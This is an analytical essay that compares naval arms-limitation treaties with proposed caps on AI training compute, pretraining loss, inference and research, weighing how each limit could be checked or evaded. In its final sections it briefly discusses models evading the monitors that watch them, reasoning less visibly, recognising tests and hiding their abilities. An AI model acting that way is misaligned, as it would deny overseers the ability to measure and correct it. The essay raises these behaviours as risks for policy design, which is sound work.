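The Washington treaty limited both the size of a battleship and the total tonnage of a battle fleet. Most proposed limits on AI apply only to the individual model, so they are more like the London treaty of 1936, which limited the size of individual ships but not total tonnage.

| Limit | What it restricts in each ship or model | Does it restrict the total? | What it leaves free |
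|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, battleships | Tonnage and guns | Yes | Speed, armour, aiming instruments |
| Washington, carriers | Tonnage and guns | Yes | Aircraft |
| London, 1936 | Tonnage and guns | No | Number of ships |
| Cap on training FLOP | Computation in training | No | Number of models, copies, inference |
| Cap on pretraining loss | Quality of prediction | No | Post-training, copies, inference |

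The absence of a total limit matters more for AI because models can be copied with almost no effort. The United States had to build each *Essex*-class carrier separately and train a new crew for it. A company that improves a model by post-training can give the improved version to all its users the same day. One successful effort outside the cap can therefore have a much wider effect than one good ship, which gives companies more reason to shift their work there.

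Running the copies still takes chips. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times more inference, the same chips could run only 10,000 copies instead of a million. A cap that pushed companies towards heavy inference would therefore at first give the world fewer copies of the most capable systems. Stealing such a model would also be less useful, since the thief would have to pay for the inference. The naval comparison leaves out these benefits of displacement.

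### Speed and secrecy

Even converting a finished tender into a carrier could take almost a year, so the four months' notice required by the 1936 treaty before a navy laid a keel was reasonable. In four months an AI company might change its scaffolding dozens of times, trying new approaches and replacing those that fail. This speed makes a shift to uncapped capabilities more likely and gives regulators less time to notice it.

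The new form may also be harder to monitor. Carriers were as conspicuous as battleships, so Japan's tenders are a closer comparison, because observers could see the ships but not what the navy meant to do with them. Similarly, a government can see a data centre without knowing whether it is training a forbidden model, serving customers or running a thousand agents on one research problem. Ord adds that companies can spread inference over many sites more easily than a large training run, so a government that watches only the largest data centres could miss much of it. Scher and colleagues would monitor far smaller sites, including any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

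Daley argues that the access needed to check an AI agreement can also expose a country's secrets, so each side will want to accept less of it. He begins with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which required the most intrusive checks. An AI agreement could similarly limit large training runs, which are fairly easy to see, but leave out inference because neither side wants inspectors looking at how it uses its models. The desire for secrecy would then make displacement more likely, even if the negotiators knew about the gap.

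### A shift that came before any cap

AI companies moved effort into post-training and inference when no law stopped them from pretraining larger models, and they had good reason to do so regardless of the law. Ord describes reports from late 2024 that larger pretraining runs had produced only modest gains, possibly because the companies were short of good training data. At about the same time, OpenAI showed that it could improve results on hard mathematics with more reinforcement learning or more inference.

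This makes the recent history of AI weak evidence that caps cause displacement, though it shows how readily companies turn to other methods when pretraining stops yielding enough improvement. The naval treaty's effect is also hard to isolate, because American officers wanted large carriers before 1922 and France wanted submarines for its own reasons. But historians can compare five navies that signed the same treaty and responded differently. No group of AI companies has yet worked under a common cap while others had no cap.

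## What kind of limit could follow capability as it moves?

A limit would follow capability best if it applied to finished AI systems or to the research that improves them, because it would then cover gains from post-training and scaffolding as well as pretraining. Such limits are also the hardest to define and check. Limits on training compute are easier to check, and one draft treaty extends them to post-training, but they leave out most inference.

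| Limit | Shift it would catch | What it would miss | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for models trained to use much inference | Small models that gain from long reasoning | Even smaller models with very heavy inference | Developers' training records |
| Cap on FLOP in training and post-training | More reinforcement learning | Better methods, scaffolding, inference | Inspectors in data centres |
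| Duties for heavy inference | Long reasoning, repeated attempts, teams of agents | Big jobs split into small ones | Logs of computer use |
| Limits on research | Better methods for any stage | Work that needs few people or machines | Interviews, whistleblowers, audits of computer use |
| Tests of the finished system | Gains from any source | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal | Evaluators inside the companies |

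### A lower threshold for reasoning models

In early 2025, Ord argued that inference could defeat training thresholds and suggested a possible fix. The law would cover every model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had post-trained them to benefit from heavy inference. A regulator could check both conditions from training records before anyone used the model.

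His rule of thumb, with its factor of 0.7, shows what the lower line would catch. To make up a hundredfold gap in pretraining, a developer would need

10^(2 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 700 times more inference.

The lower line is therefore about right for models that can make good use of several hundred times the usual inference. A model that could use 10,000 times the usual amount would need only about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining to match one pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, so it would fall below both lines.

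Ord disliked the added complexity and the loss of a bright line. Since he wrote, the leading companies have trained most of their best models to reason at length, so for them the rule would amount to a single threshold of 10^24 FLOP. That would be simpler, but it would cover many more models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 that had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Reporting duties for that many models would be manageable, but a ban would be a much bigger step.

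### Draft treaties that cap training

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would limit the training of new models to 10^24 FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a country would have to hand over the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These runs could use only methods on an approved list.

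A separate rule for existing models forbids any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Many of these models are free to download, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them, but could stop anyone from retraining them heavily. The limit is strict, since the developer in the earlier example could spend 400 times as much, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, on reinforcement learning before reaching California's threshold. A cap on pretraining loss would still allow that reinforcement learning, while this rule would prevent most of it. However, the limit as worded applies to each run, so negotiators would have to decide whether ten consecutive runs on the same model count as one.

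An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and a co-author also set its ban at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. It prohibited possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, which would have made dozens of models already in use illegal. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using those models, which makes their draft easier to accept but leaves more capability available.

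Both drafts allow their limits to be changed. Miotti's called for a conference at least once a year, on the grounds that better methods, including new ways of prompting a model, would make smaller amounts of computation dangerous. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the head of a technical agency change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it.

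Scher and colleagues would check the limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, into declared facilities. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a banned run would be hard to complete on a cluster small enough to stay undeclared. Finding larger hidden clusters would be harder. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult.

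The draft limits the size of training runs, but not how many chips a country may own or how much it may use permitted models. Its definition of training methods excludes prompting because prompting does not change a model's parameters, and it presumably excludes scaffolding for the same reason.

### Duties attached to inference

A law could fill that gap by regulating inference directly. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training thresholds still help identify models that need attention, but that governments also need rules for how people run them. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed an international agency to oversee training and running AI. The hardware's custodians would report how much computation they used, and later the hardware would report it automatically. The agency could lower the permitted amount of computation as methods improved.

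Suppose a law required a safety review for any job that used more than 10^20 FLOP of inference. The GPT-4-sized model in the earlier example could give about 100,000 ordinary answers with that much compute, so the rule would not affect people asking a chatbot for recipes. But a company could avoid the review by splitting a job into 1,000 requests of 10^17 FLOP each and using scaffolding to combine the answers. It would not need a large data centre, because sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed could do 10^20 FLOP in about three and a half hours. The MIRI draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored.

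An inspector would need to know which requests belonged together, and perhaps what they contained, to tell one large job from 100,000 customers. This example suggests why Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training. They hope to avoid controls on inference by stopping training before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe in use. They accept that if such a model already existed, governments would have to control both training and inference. Their draft dates from November 2025, and every year of delay adds stronger models to those it would leave in use.

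Ord objects that present laws identify dangerous objects, whereas a limit that included inference would depend on how a model was used. The same model could be exempt when it summarised a letter and regulated when it spent a week on a chemistry problem. A hospital or university might then face duties meant for AI companies. Governments could exempt particular fields, as the MIRI draft's training rules allow for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but each exemption would give people a reason to pass off other work as exempt.

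### Limits on research

A fixed FLOP cap would allow stronger models every year as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold in four years. Sixteen H100s that would need two years to train a model today could then train an equally capable one in about nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite another estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

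Kaplan expects research to weaken FLOP limits too. He thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. The company would still need a lot of computation for experiments.

For this reason the MIRI draft would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Its drafters call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments could interview these people, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of check that could support such a ban, but leaves open which research the ban should cover.

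That boundary may be the harder problem. A new training method may take up only a few pages of mathematics and code, and researchers might develop it to make models safer. The researchers who would be interviewed are also doing less of the work themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). As that share rises, interviews with human researchers will reveal less, and records of what the computers were doing will matter more.

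*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes starting from those records. Each company would log all its computer use, sort it into work that improves capabilities and work that does not, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would check the result. The companies would then agree to limit the share that goes to capabilities research. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and the share that serves customers rises to 51 per cent.

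This limit would cover pretraining experiments, reinforcement learning and research by the company's own AI agents, so moving computers from one of these to another would not free up any allowance. Ordinary customers could keep using AI, and would probably get more of it. The limit would miss research run on computers the company did not report, and it depends on the company classifying its work honestly. A company might call a project a safety test when its main effect was to improve the next model.

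Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count some harmless work as capabilities research rather than let work that improves capabilities escape the limit. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would give the company no reason to move computers to safety research. The paper treats work that uses little computation as negligible. That assumption is weakest for scaffolding, which a few engineers can improve in an afternoon, although testing the improvements on long tasks would use inference that counts toward the limit.

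Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail if companies were determined to get around it. With stronger auditing, they think they could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means percentage points, a company with a 15 per cent allowance might be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than it should. In a summary with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability as AI improves itself) by a year. They expect a year would most likely be too short, and would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

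### Progress that builds up behind a limit

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an analysis of loss caps on 2 December 2026. In it, Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version of the limit that Pachocki proposed, under which no company would train a model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They judge the cap incomplete and open to gaming, and warn that unused progress in pretraining would accumulate while it was in force.

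Research done during a cap could lead to a large drop in loss once the cap ended. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.156 a year. If research continued at that pace through a six-month cap, the company could be ready to lower its loss by 0.078 when the cap ended, which is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This estimate is probably near the upper end, since part of the fall in 2026 may have come from a backlog of earlier research, and researchers learn more slowly when they cannot try out a method at full scale.

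Other limits have the same problem in different forms. A company that moves computers out of capabilities research can move them back. If it waits before using a new model, it has a stronger one ready when the wait ends. Under a loss cap, companies store up somewhat less progress than they would under a cap on all capabilities, because they can use some of it in post-training.

Larsen and colleagues nonetheless think the cap would be better than none. Stored progress makes a cap harmful only if the later rush does more harm than the delay did good. If governments used the delay to improve monitoring, or raised the limit in small steps, a damaging rush might never happen. Gaps in coverage do not by themselves make the cap harmful either. Ivanov's results suggest that the cap could slow progress substantially even if it did not cover post-training.

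Larsen and colleagues' case for a loss cap is strongest if the cap leads to broader limits and weakest if companies adopt it and then stop negotiating. They think it is more likely to help than to crowd out better agreements. The naval powers extended their limits to cruisers and submarines in 1930, eight years after they capped battleships, but a delay that long would be far too slow for AI.

They also want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post did not provide for. Auditors would read the training code and data to look for tricks that worsen the loss without weakening the model. They might also give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. In some cases even a competent auditor could not tell whether a company had cheated or had a good reason to change its methods.

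What a company does during the pause also matters. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. If its researchers actually switch to that work, less unused progress will build up than if they spend the six weeks perfecting the next pretraining run.

### Testing the finished system

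Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three measures. A capability index would score the model after post-training, and tests would check whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it. The third measure would track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved, since his main aim is to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

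A capability index would rise whether gains came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, so a company could not escape the limit by changing its methods. The index could also cover scaffolding if evaluators used the best available. Kaplan adds that the index would be harder to game than a model's loss. A company would have to sell a weaker product or lie to lower its capability score, whereas it can easily make a model's loss look worse because customers never see it.

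That argument works better for released models than for unreleased ones, and the strongest models are often unreleased. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. Amodei has also proposed a waiting period, described in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), during which a company would not use a newly trained frontier model to develop stronger AI, giving evaluators time to test it.

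The tests of evasion address one of OpenAI's worries about better pretraining. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this evidence but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Two systems with the same capability score could differ greatly in how easily they evade a monitor, so a single index would not be enough.

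A test score is less objective than a count of FLOP. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores can depend heavily on the token budget, so a rule would have to fix that budget, the tools and the number of attempts. It would also have to specify the index. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index and 147.1 on Epoch AI's, so a limit of 148 would forbid it on the first and allow it on the second. Tests also become less useful over time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

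Models may also recognise when someone is testing them. Kaplan reports an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the strongest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. He takes this as early evidence that better pretrained models are easier to align. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was in a test, which may partly explain its score. A model with that awareness could also hide its abilities during a test.

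Timing is also a problem. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settled for FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A naval architect could calculate a battleship's displacement from the drawings, whereas an AI company might not discover that its model exceeded a capability limit until the model existed and could be stolen. Pretraining loss helps because developers can use it to roughly forecast capabilities before reinforcement learning begins.

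Outsiders have already tried to measure how much AI speeds up research. METR examined about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from AI's help. Anthropic also publishes its own figures on AI's share of the work, the oversight of its agents and the allocation of its computers in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

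METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A competitor that agreed to hold back because of such an assessment would have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence the competitor could not see.
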